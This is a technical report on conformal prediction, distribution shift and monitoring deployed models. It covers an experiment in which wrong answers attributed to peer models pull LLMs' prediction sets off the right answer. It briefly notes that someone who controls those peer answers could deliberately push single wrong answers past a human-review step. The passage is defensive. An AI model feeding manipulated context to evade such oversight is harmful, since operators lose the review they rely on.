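*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range by which a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. This would happen if under-25s made up 5% of patients and the ranges were right for everybody else.

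Coverage of 95% for every individual would be better, but earlier work had ruled this out. Without assumptions about the data, a method can't exclude the possibility that one patient responds quite differently from all similar patients, so its ranges would have to be infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker aim, 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to allow misses for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. The resulting ranges are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

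A developer can still get coverage for groups named in advance by calibrating each group separately, but this takes a lot of labelled cases. At 90% coverage, if a group has fewer than nine calibration cases, every prediction set for that group will contain every possible answer.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases and no tied scores, a system's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of such systems would stay below 85% for as long as they kept the same cutoff. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives a bound on the expected gap between actual and target coverage. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving the bound takes about four times as many cases.

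### When the question stays the same and the score moves

Most of the distribution shifts described so far changed the system's inputs, as cloud changes a satellite image. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su kept the questions the same and changed what the model read alongside them. They gave four open language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after seeing answers attributed to six other models. Those answers were all wrong, all right or divided.

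Hu and Su calibrated the prediction sets for 90% coverage on the answers the models gave alone. Coverage fell to 73.9% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when the peers were divided or all correct. In a larger run with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 69.8% when the peers agreed on a wrong answer.

The paper illustrates the mechanism with made-up numbers. Suppose calibration produced the rule "keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.42". Answering alone, the model gives the right option a probability of 0.55, so the set contains only that option. After reading the wrong answers, the model gives the right option 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong one. The set has one answer both times, and the model's highest probability has gone up. An operator who tracked set sizes or average confidence would see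 nothing wrong.

In one run, the right answer dropped out of the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points.

### How the average hid the worst cases

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor and sorted the questions by the probability it assigned to the right answer without peers.

| Questions, from least to most probability on the right answer | Coverage, no peers | Coverage, all peers wrong |
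|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% |

Coverage fell from 87% to 47% in the second row, where the model was unsure but its sets had usually contained the right answer. The lowest tenth had poor coverage from the start because it contained nearly all of the misses that a 90% guarantee allows. Its coverage rose slightly because the predictor was already confidently wrong on those questions and the peers' answers moved some probability away from its mistakes, so the gain is not evidence of robustness.

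The figures in the second row are imprecise. They come from about 30 of 300 questions and varied by about 20 points between random splits of the data. The direction of the change is more certain, because coverage in the corresponding group fell for each of the four models, by 10 to 51 points.

Hu and Su call the overall coverage of 76% reassuring, though an operator who compared it with a 90% target would probably notice the shortfall. The problem would be much harder to see in the average if wrong peers were rare. If they appeared in a random tenth of cases, overall coverage would be 88.7%, which is hard to distinguish from 90% without thousands of labelled cases.

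The failure also affects which cases reach a person, because a common rule is to act when the set contains one answer and ask a person otherwise. In 12% of the questions where wrong peers turned the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only a wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested separately, the figure was 71%. Anyone who can influence the answers that appear to come from the other models could cause this failure deliberately.

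### Weighted conformal prediction corrects a change in inputs

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues give demographic change as an example of such a change. The 2019 method weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of input is now divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

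Suppose half of 200 calibration cases came in by day and half by night, and the prediction sets miss the true answer in 5% of the day cases and 15% of the night cases, or 10% overall. If 80% of new cases come in at night, the same sets miss 13%. Weighted conformal prediction counts each night case as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 cases and each day case as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, then loosens the cutoff until the weighted miss rate is back to about 10%. Uneven weights make the result noisier, because they reduce the effective sample size. The standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective sample size of about 147 for these 200 cases.

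Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after one. Weighting by the true ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the true ratio, so they also estimated it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no correct answers. Weighting by the estimated ratio gave 91.0% coverage.

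Weighting doesn't change the cutoff in the peer experiment, because the questions are the same with and without peers, so every ratio is 1. Treating the peers' messages as part of the input doesn't help either, because the method can only reweight kinds of input that appear in the calibration data, and the models answered the calibration questions without peers.

The weights can also fail when the inputs really have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied the method to four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. For three of them, the embeddings had so many dimensions that the classifier used to estimate the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. As a result, every calibration case got the minimum weight the software allowed. Equal weights amount to no correction, and the software gave no warning.

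Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on one kind of new prompt from 55.5% to 88.5% for one classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another. Leong cautions that the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more than the inputs had changed. An operator who uses weighting should check the weights, because if they are all equal after an alarm for changed inputs, the correction is probably not working.

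### Recalibrating under the new conditions

Calibrating each model separately, another standard repair, did not solve the problem in the peer experiment. When the peers were unanimously wrong, coverage with separate cutoffs stayed at 90% for Gemma 9B but was 74% for Mistral 7B, 72% for Llama 8B and 61% for Qwen 7B.

Calibrating on answers that the models gave after reading peers' wrong answers restored overall coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage to 84% in the group where it had fallen to 47%. The new cutoff kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.009, down from 0.103. The average set therefore grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so it does little more than rule out one answer.

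The system decided 44.6% of cases by itself when the models answered alone, 9.2% with wrong peers and the old cutoff, and 3.6% after recalibration. Hu and Su contrast the first and last figures, but most of the drop between them came from the peers.

This repair requires the developer to know the conditions of use in advance and to have labelled cases from them. A developer who knows that a model will read other models' answers can at least include such answers, some of them wrong, in the calibration data. It is harder to know how often the answers will be wrong in service. Coverage will fall short again if they are wrong more often than in the calibration data, and the sets will be larger than necessary if they are wrong less often. Hu and Su leave calibration on such mixtures to future work.

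### Adjusting the error level as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to know what has changed. It keeps a working error level, $\alpha_t$, and builds each set as if that were the target miss rate, so a lower level produces wider sets. After each case, the software checks whether the set contained the right answer and updates the level:

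$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the real target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each success raises the level by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine successes and one miss cancel out. If 26% of sets miss, as in the peer experiment, the level at first falls by an average of 0.01 × (0.26 − 0.10) = 0.0016 per case, and the sets widen.

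The level falls more slowly as the sets widen, because wider sets miss less often. In the peer experiment, sets built for 95% coverage missed 13.6% of the time under wrong peers, and sets built for 99% hardly ever missed, so the level would probably settle between 0.05 and 0.01. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 would take roughly 60 cases if the miss rate falls steadily between those levels. Adaptation would not make the sets more useful. With the averaged predictor targeting 95% coverage, the sets contained 3.3 of the four options on average, and the system decided 2.6% of cases itself. Nobody has reported running the adaptive method on this problem, but Hu and Su list online methods among the repairs worth testing.

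Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on a simulation of the 2020 US election night, predicting vote totals in about 3,000 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone, so the kind of county changed abruptly several times. With a fixed error level, coverage dropped sharply around those changes, while the adaptive method kept it close to 90%.

Their guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but only on average over a long run. With the settings above and a starting level of 0.10, the average miss rate after T cases is within 91/T of the target. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 9,100 cases. After 100 cases the bound is 91 points, which rules out almost nothing. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that even useless sets can meet a long-run target. For example, a system could meet a 10%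 target by listing every possible answer in nine cases out of ten and no answer in the tenth.

A larger step size makes the method respond faster but also makes the level swing more, even when nothing has changed. Gui and colleagues explain why some of this swinging is unavoidable. Even a perfect method's miss rate would vary around 10% by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points over 10,000 cases. An algorithm that has to keep its average miss rate closer to 10% than that must keep widening and narrowing its sets to offset chance variation. Gui and colleagues show that a looser requirement avoids this constant adjustment. Their own algorithm uses ordinary conformal sets and intervenes only when the average is about to leave the permitted range.

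### Why late answers weaken the adaptive method

Adaptive conformal inference needs the right answer soon after each decision. An electricity forecaster gets it within hours, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that the long-run bound grows in proportion to the delay. If each answer arrives 20 cases late, the 9,100 cases in the example become 182,000. In their simulations, longer delays also deepened the temporary drop in coverage after an abrupt shift.

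*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) also warns of overshoot, because the system makes several predictions before it can see the effect of an update. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system requests labels only in some cases, which helps when they are expensive but available.

El Halabi and Brandt recommend reporting coverage for the worst stretch of cases along with the average. In a run of 7,000 cases, a stretch of 100 with 60% coverage lowers the average by only 0.4 percentage points. The largest gap between actual and target coverage in any window of 100 cases would show the drop clearly, though some windows will look bad by chance.

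### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

An assessor can ask four questions about any system that claims a coverage guarantee.

1. **Which cases did the developer calibrate on?** The answer should give their number, dates and sources, and explain how the developer selected them. If the selection left out hard cases or those that staff handled, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.
2. **In what context did the system score those cases?** The prompt, the retrieved documents and any messages from other models should match those in service. Confidence measured without that context is a poor substitute for a test. When answering alone, Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B gave the right answer almost the same average probability, about 0.75. Under unanimous wrong peers, Gemma switched away from a right answer 16% of the time and Qwen 76%.
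3. **For which subgroups has the developer measured coverage?** The developer should report it separately for the groups that matter, including cases with low confidence, and give the average set size for each. High coverage is worth little if the sets list nearly every answer.
4. **When did anyone last check coverage on cases from service, and on how many?** A random sample of 100 labelled cases is enough to expose a fall from 90% to 74%. Estimating coverage to within 3 points takes about 400. With 30 cases from a subgroup, the margin is about 11 points, so the check would catch a collapse like the one from 87% to 47% but could easily miss a fall to 80%.

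## Choosing what to monitor when correct answers arrive late or never

A lender may wait years to learn whether a decision was correct, and the operator of a content filter may never learn whether it removed the right posts. Without correct answers, an operator can still monitor the system's inputs, outputs and confidence. Monitoring these can reveal many failures early, but some failures don't affect any of them.

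### What no monitor can detect without labels

Suppose a lender's system approves people who have steady jobs at a local factory, and the factory then announces that it will close. The next applicants have the same incomes and histories as the last ones, so the system approves them with the same confidence, but more of them will default. No monitor without labels can detect this change, because such monitors use only the system's inputs and outputs, which are the same before and after the announcement.

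Concept shift is a change in the right answers to the same inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme version by swapping the right answers in ten datasets and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, the AUROC of their label-free detector stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their sampling had also disturbed the inputs slightly.

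### Harmful and harmless shifts

A monitor can also raise an alarm about a change that does no damage. Suppose a bank's classifier misclassifies 20% of new customers and 5% of existing ones. New customers make up 30% of cases, existing customers who use the website make up 35%, and existing customers who use a branch make up the other 35%. The table shows what happens when 20% of all cases move from one group to another.

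| Change in the mix | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| From branch to new customers | 12.5% |
| From branch to website | 9.5% |
| From new customers to branch | 6.5% |

A measure of how far the mix has moved gives the same value for all three changes, though one is harmful, one is neutral and one is an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues prove the general rule. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the old and new shares of group k, and $e_k$ is its error rate, then

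$$\text{drop in accuracy} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,e_k$$

Only cases that the model gets wrong contribute to the sum, and nobody can locate those reliably without labels.

One study compared 15 existing label-free signals on 14 datasets, including medical records, census data, photographs and online comments. On seven datasets, the new data lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. On the other seven, accuracy fell by less or rose. For example, the accuracy of a model that predicted whether people had high incomes rose from 82% to 91% on data about women, fewer of whom had high incomes. Twelve of the 15 signals raised an alarm on practically every batch, whether or not the change was harmful.

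### Average confidence and its spread

The easiest signal to monitor is the average confidence over the last few hundred cases, compared with the average for ordinary batches. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 200 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so a fall of 0.03 is unlikely to be chance. The operator should also plot the spread of scores, because a batch with half its scores at 0.6 and half at 1.0 has the same average as one with every score at 0.8.

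In the comparison, this signal detected a surprisingly high 95% of batches, averaged over the seven harmful shifts. However, it also raised false alarms 55% of the time on the harmless shifts.

Monitoring confidence misses any failure in which confidence stays high, such as the confident errors on cloudy satellite images. Confidence can also rise as accuracy falls. In the example at the start of the report, average confidence went from 0.75 to 0.93 while accuracy went from 75% to 55%, so an alarm triggered only by drops in confidence would have missed the failure.

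Average confidence can be used to estimate accuracy if it is still calibrated. A fall from 0.85 to 0.75 would then mean ten more errors per hundred cases. However, a confidence collapse puts that calibration in doubt.

### The mix of predicted classes

The operator can also count how often the system gives each answer. This catches a classifier that has started to give one answer to nearly everything, and it works even when the system reports no confidence. It misses errors that cancel out, as when a classifier mistakes A for B as often as B for A.

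A change in the mix of outputs has at least two possible explanations. Suppose a test flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and 10% of patients are sick. It then flags 12.5% of all patients. If that rises to 20%, the test may still be working properly and the share of sick patients may have doubled to 20%, or the test may have begun to flag about 13% of healthy patients instead of 5%.

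Hospitals faced this ambiguity in 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
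|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share rose partly because there were fewer patients. If the missing patients had never set off alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise to 21% came from 410 extra alerts a day. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of those alerts may have been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the counts don't show whether it had got worse.

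The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Pausing them may have been sensible even if they were accurate, because staff had less time to respond and many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was already outside its earlier range of 9–10% one week after the first case, when the daily count still looked normal. Monitoring the share might have given Michigan about two weeks' more warning, though the hospital's own figures may have moved differently from the total. The daily count is still worth plotting because it determines the workload. A hospital would have needed to review separate random samples of patients with and without alerts to find out whether the model had got worse.

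A medical journal letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), recommends that hospitals set up procedures for monitoring and updating AI systems. The first item on its checklist is whether new types of device are feeding data to the model, a possibility that is quick to rule out.

### Distance from the training data

The operator can store a network's embeddings for a sample of training cases and measure how far each new case is from its nearest stored neighbours. If the average distance for a batch is well above that of ordinary batches, the inputs have probably changed. This can detect changes such as a new camera or a new type of customer, even when the network's confidence stays high.

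The drawback is frequent false alarms. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance flagged 86% of the harmful batches on average, but it also flagged 86% of the harmless ones. In one case, it flagged only 10% of the batches from a newly collected set of photographs, even though accuracy was 12 points lower than on the older set the new photographs were meant to match.

Embedding distance can detect a change in the input only if the change moves the embeddings. Cloud hardly moved the satellite encoders' embeddings, so distance would have been a weak alarm. Simple measurements of the raw input, such as brightness, sharpness or the share of missing fields, can be checked without relying on the network.

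### Disagreement between independently built models

Without any labels, the operator can run a second model on the same cases and count how often the two disagree. If each case has one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so the average of their two error rates is at least half the disagreement rate. If disagreement jumps from 6% to 30%, the models' average error rate is then at least 15%.

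Two models can agree and both be wrong, especially if they share training data or an encoder. The second model should therefore use different data and a different design where possible, although this makes it more expensive to build. Kirsch's experiments showed that the operator also has to remeasure the normal level of disagreement after moving to a larger model.

### Combining features and confidence in tabular models

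Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a method for cases where building a second model is impractical. It tests how easily a model such as TabPFN or TabICL can be made to contradict itself. Both models were trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies a table of labelled rows, and the model predicts labels for new rows without further training.

1. **Set aside an anchor set.** These are labelled rows from ordinary data.
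2. **Record the predictions.** Run the model on a new batch of 128 unlabelled rows and store its answers.
3. **Retrain the last layers briefly.** For 50 steps, train them to stay right on the anchor set and, at the same time, to stop giving the stored answers on the new batch.
4. **Measure the loss on the anchor set.** Compare it with the losses from 50 ordinary batches, and raise an alarm if it falls in the lowest 5%.

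A low loss is the warning sign, which may seem backwards. If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, changing the answers on one set damages the answers on the other, and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the model can change its answers there and still improve on the anchor set. In one training step of size η, the anchor loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\bigl(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + \langle g_a, g_e\rangle\bigr)$$

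where $g_a$ and $g_e$ are the gradients for the two aims. If $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$ is 1 and the second term is −0.8, the aims conflict and the loss falls by only 0.2η. If the second term is 0, the loss falls by η.

With 50 ordinary batches, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7% if the new batch comes from the same distribution and the settings were fixed before the test. There is no comparable guarantee of detecting a harmful shift. The theorem on detection requires extremely unfamiliar inputs, and its condition failed on all ten datasets checked. The conflict between gradients still behaved as predicted on nine of the ten, so the explanation is probably right even where the theorem doesn't apply.

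With TabICL, CALD detected 95% of harmful batches on average and raised no alarm on 57% of harmless ones. The corresponding figures for average confidence, the signal that needs the least computation, were 95% and 45%, so CALD's gain was modest. CALD is also slow. On a high-end graphics processor, it took 2.8 seconds per batch with TabICL and 8.4 seconds with TabPFN, while the other signals took less than 0.7 seconds. Running CALD with 10 steps instead of 50 usually gave nearly the same AUROC.

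The researchers then added a second condition, that average confidence must have dropped. The figures below are averages over 15 datasets, using TabPFN and one fixed setting.

| Alarm rule | Harmful batches detected | Harmless batches with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence drop alone | 97% | 76% |
| Both together | 77% | 83% |

The second row is at least as interesting as the improvement from the first row to the third, which Nguyen and colleagues emphasise. The confidence drop alone detected far more harmful shifts than the combination, with only slightly more false alarms. The combination requires both signals, so it misses any shift that either one misses. On two of the datasets, CALD detected only about a third of the harmful batches, so the combination did no better there.

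The confidence condition assumes that the model is calibrated on ordinary data and that its confidence on very unfamiliar inputs still matches how often it is right. The operator can check the first assumption but can't check the second without labels. If the model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, the condition would cancel alarms that CALD had raised correctly. For a system prone to confident errors, it would be safer to let either signal prompt a closer look and to require both only before a disruptive step, such as shutting the system down.

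### Consistency over time

Many systems make repeated judgments about the same object, patient or account. The operator can link these judgments and count how often the label changes, or measure how far an estimate jumps between readings. Innovation tests for tracking filters use the same idea. If the label for one object changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle", at least one label was wrong, so this check can reveal errors without a second model. It misses stable mistakes, such as labelling a person as a signpost in every frame.

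On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her until the crash, but never correctly predicted her path or slowed for her.

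The changing labels caused the wrong prediction, according to a passage of the board's report quoted in Streetsblog SF (2019). *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the label changed. A speed estimate needs at least two positions, so a reset removes the evidence that an object is moving. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the woman as stationary and planned to steer around her. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan.

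The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of a crash, and it relied on the operator to take over. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact, with a television show streaming on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The car could have stopped in time if the software had started braking within the first few seconds after detecting the pedestrian. It was travelling at 45 mph and was roughly 100 m away when it detected her, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 30 m. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this assessment itself, after it knew what had happened.

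A monitor could have counted label changes for objects near the car's planned path. But labels for distant objects may change often, and braking hard every time would also be dangerous. Slowing gently does much less harm when the alarm is false. The software should also keep an object's past positions when its label changes, since the new label doesn't affect where the object has been.

### A small random sample checked by people

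People can label a random sample of the cases the system decided itself. This is the most expensive signal per case, but the only one here that can detect concept shift. A few cases are enough to expose a severe collapse. In the bad week of the opening example, a random sample of 20 cases the system decided itself would include five or more errors 98% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if their stated confidence of 0.95 had been correct.

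The sample has to be random, because the cases staff already review are mostly low-confidence ones and complaints come from people unhappy with a decision. Early labels can also be unrepresentative. A lender learns of a default within months but of full repayment only after years, so the first outcomes make a new group of loans look worse than it is. The lender should compare the loans issued each month with earlier loans at the same age.

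An operator can label a larger share of suspicious cases, as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling. If people check one in ten of the cases where two models disagree and one in a hundred of the rest, each checked disagreement should count as 10 cases and each other checked case as 100.

### Adding model-made labels to a few true ones

A second model can label thousands of cases cheaply, but its errors will bias the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of true labels to remove that bias.

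Suppose the deployed system disagrees with the second model's labels on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled cases. On another 100 cases, which people have also labelled, it disagrees with the second model on 10% but is really wrong on 15%. The model-made labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. In general,

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\bar{s}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \bigl(\bar{t} - \eta\,\bar{s}\bigr)_{\text{labelled}}$$

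where $\bar{t}$ is the error rate by true labels, $\bar{s}$ is the error rate by model-made labels, and η is a weight that controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Here η is 1.

The estimate is more precise because the two kinds of error overlap. If nine of the 100 labelled cases are errors by both standards, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 from the true labels alone. People would have to label about 163 cases to get the same precision without the second model. A poor second model doesn't bias the result, and the software lowers η automatically when past data show that that model's labels are of little use.

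Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with model-made labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
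| Language model, harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

In the image test, a method with no true labels never raised an alarm. Model-made labels help a little, but the delays are still long. At 16 cases per step, the image classifier handled about 2,560 cases between passing the limit and the alarm. This is partly because the method averages over the whole period, so hundreds of good early steps dilute the bad ones. The tests also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a lower false-alarm limit would make the delays longer. A better second model shortens the delay. In the language-model test, the alarm came at about step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and step 509 with labels from a small Qwen model.

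The true labels must come from a random sample of the same cases that the second model labels. If people label only the review queue, the correction will be wrong for everything else.

When the right answer arrives soon after every decision, the operator doesn't need labels made by a model. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation that checks for a violation at each step rather than in the average since deployment.

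### Matching what the operator sees to the next check

Most signals have more than one explanation, so the operator should compare several before acting. The causes below are the ones to consider first.

| Observed signature | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls and inputs look unfamiliar | Degraded or new kinds of input | Inspect recent raw inputs and any new devices; label a sample |
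| Confidence falls right after an update, inputs unchanged | New confidence scale | Run both versions on the same labelled cases |
| Confidence rises and one class dominates | Collapse during adaptation, or a real run of one class | Compare with a frozen copy of the model |
| Confidence is nearly the same for every case | Saturated confidence, or a default value from a software fault | Plot raw scores separately for right and wrong answers |
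| Alert share rises, software unchanged | More real cases, or more false alarms | Label random samples with and without alerts; check staff workload |
| Inputs look unfamiliar but confidence stays high | Harmless shift, or confident errors | Label the most distant high-confidence cases first |
| Two models disagree more often | At least one is making more errors | Label a sample of the disagreements |
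| Label for one object keeps changing | Ambiguous object or unstable classifier | Keep its past positions and treat it as unknown |
| Label-free signals are steady but sampled errors rise | Concept shift, a confidence attack or faulty labels | Have a second person label the same cases, then look for a change in the right answers |

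## Setting an alarm that is fast without being false too often

Every signal in the previous section varies by chance, so the operator has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. A common method is to test each day's data separately and raise an alarm when the result would occur on only 5% of ordinary days. This method is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and it raises one every 20 ordinary days on average. The chance of getting through 14 ordinary days without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, and over 90 days it is 1%.

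A stricter daily limit only delays false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a day, they are 1,000 days apart on average, but the chance of at least one within three years is still about two in three. Testing each day separately also wastes evidence, because ten slightly bad days in a row may never set off the alarm.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The average run length (ARL) is the average number of cases before the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The lifetime false-alarm probability is the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector can't have both a finite ARL and a lifetime false-alarm probability below 1. A detector with an ARL of 10,000 cases is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, while one with a 99% chance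 of never raising a false alarm has an infinite ARL.

A detector can also have a high ARL and still raise false alarms early. One that goes off on the first case half of the time, and otherwise after 20,000 cases, has an ARL of about 10,000. The ARL-based detectors that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose also limit the chance of early false alarms. With a target ARL of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 cases is at most 1%.

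### CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) dates from 1954 and is still the standard detector for a known kind of change. Suppose a system normally gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and the operator wants to know if that rises to 15%. People check a random sample of decisions, and each checked outcome adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. This ratio is log(p₁₅/p₅), where p₁₅ and p₅ are the probabilities of that outcome at error rates of 15% and 5%.

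- A wrong decision adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10.
- A right decision adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.

The sum never falls below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the latest log-likelihood ratio. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would build up a large negative sum, and later errors would have to cancel it before they could count towards an alarm.

While the error rate is 5%, each outcome lowers the sum by 0.05 on average, so it stays near zero. At 15%, each outcome adds an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07, so the sum reaches an alarm threshold of ln 100, or 4.6, after roughly 4.6/0.07 = 66 outcomes. It can get there sooner if errors cluster. Starting from zero, five errors in a row or six among 23 outcomes are enough.

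*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives the general rule that a threshold of ln A guarantees an ARL of at least A. Here the rule guarantees only 100 outcomes, but the ARL is in fact at least 1,860, because the sum drifts down by 0.05 per outcome when nothing is wrong.

The delay depends much more on the size of the change than on the threshold. In the table, each row uses a CUSUM designed for that row's error rate.

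| Error rate rises from 5% to | Average gain per outcome | Delay, threshold ln 100 | Delay, threshold ln 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.324 | 14 outcomes | 28 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 66 | 131 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 223 | 446 |
| 7% | 0.004 | about 1,220 | about 2,450 |

Making the guarantee against false alarms a hundred times stricter only doubles the detection delay, while halving the rise to be detected, from ten points to five, more than triples it. These delays are approximate and measured in checked outcomes. At ten checks a day, 66 outcomes take about a week, plus the wait for the correct answers.

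*Beyond boundaries (2024)* recounts how the statistician Gary Lorden made the trade-off precise in 1971 by comparing detectors on their worst-case average delay at a given ARL. He found CUSUM nearly optimal. The result assumes that the operator knows the behaviour both before and after the change, but in practice the operator has to guess the behaviour after it. In the example, if the error rate settles below about 9%, the sum tends to fall, and the alarm depends on a chance cluster of errors. The operator should therefore design the CUSUM for the smallest rise worth acting on. The survey by Xie and colleagues also describes versions that try many possible error rates at once, which takes more computation.

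### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale provides the other kind of guarantee, a limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets repeatedly against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the gambler breaks even on average, but they can make the gambler rich if something has. Great wealth is therefore evidence of a change.

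The likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example form a fair bet when the error rate is 5%. An error multiplies the wealth by 3 and a right decision multiplies it by 0.895, so the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1.

| Outcome | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 |
| Right | 0.895 | 0.89 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2.68 |
| Wrong | 3 | 8.05 |
| Right | 0.895 | 7.20 |
| Wrong | 3 | 21.6 |

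Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich by luck. If nothing has changed, then for any α between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

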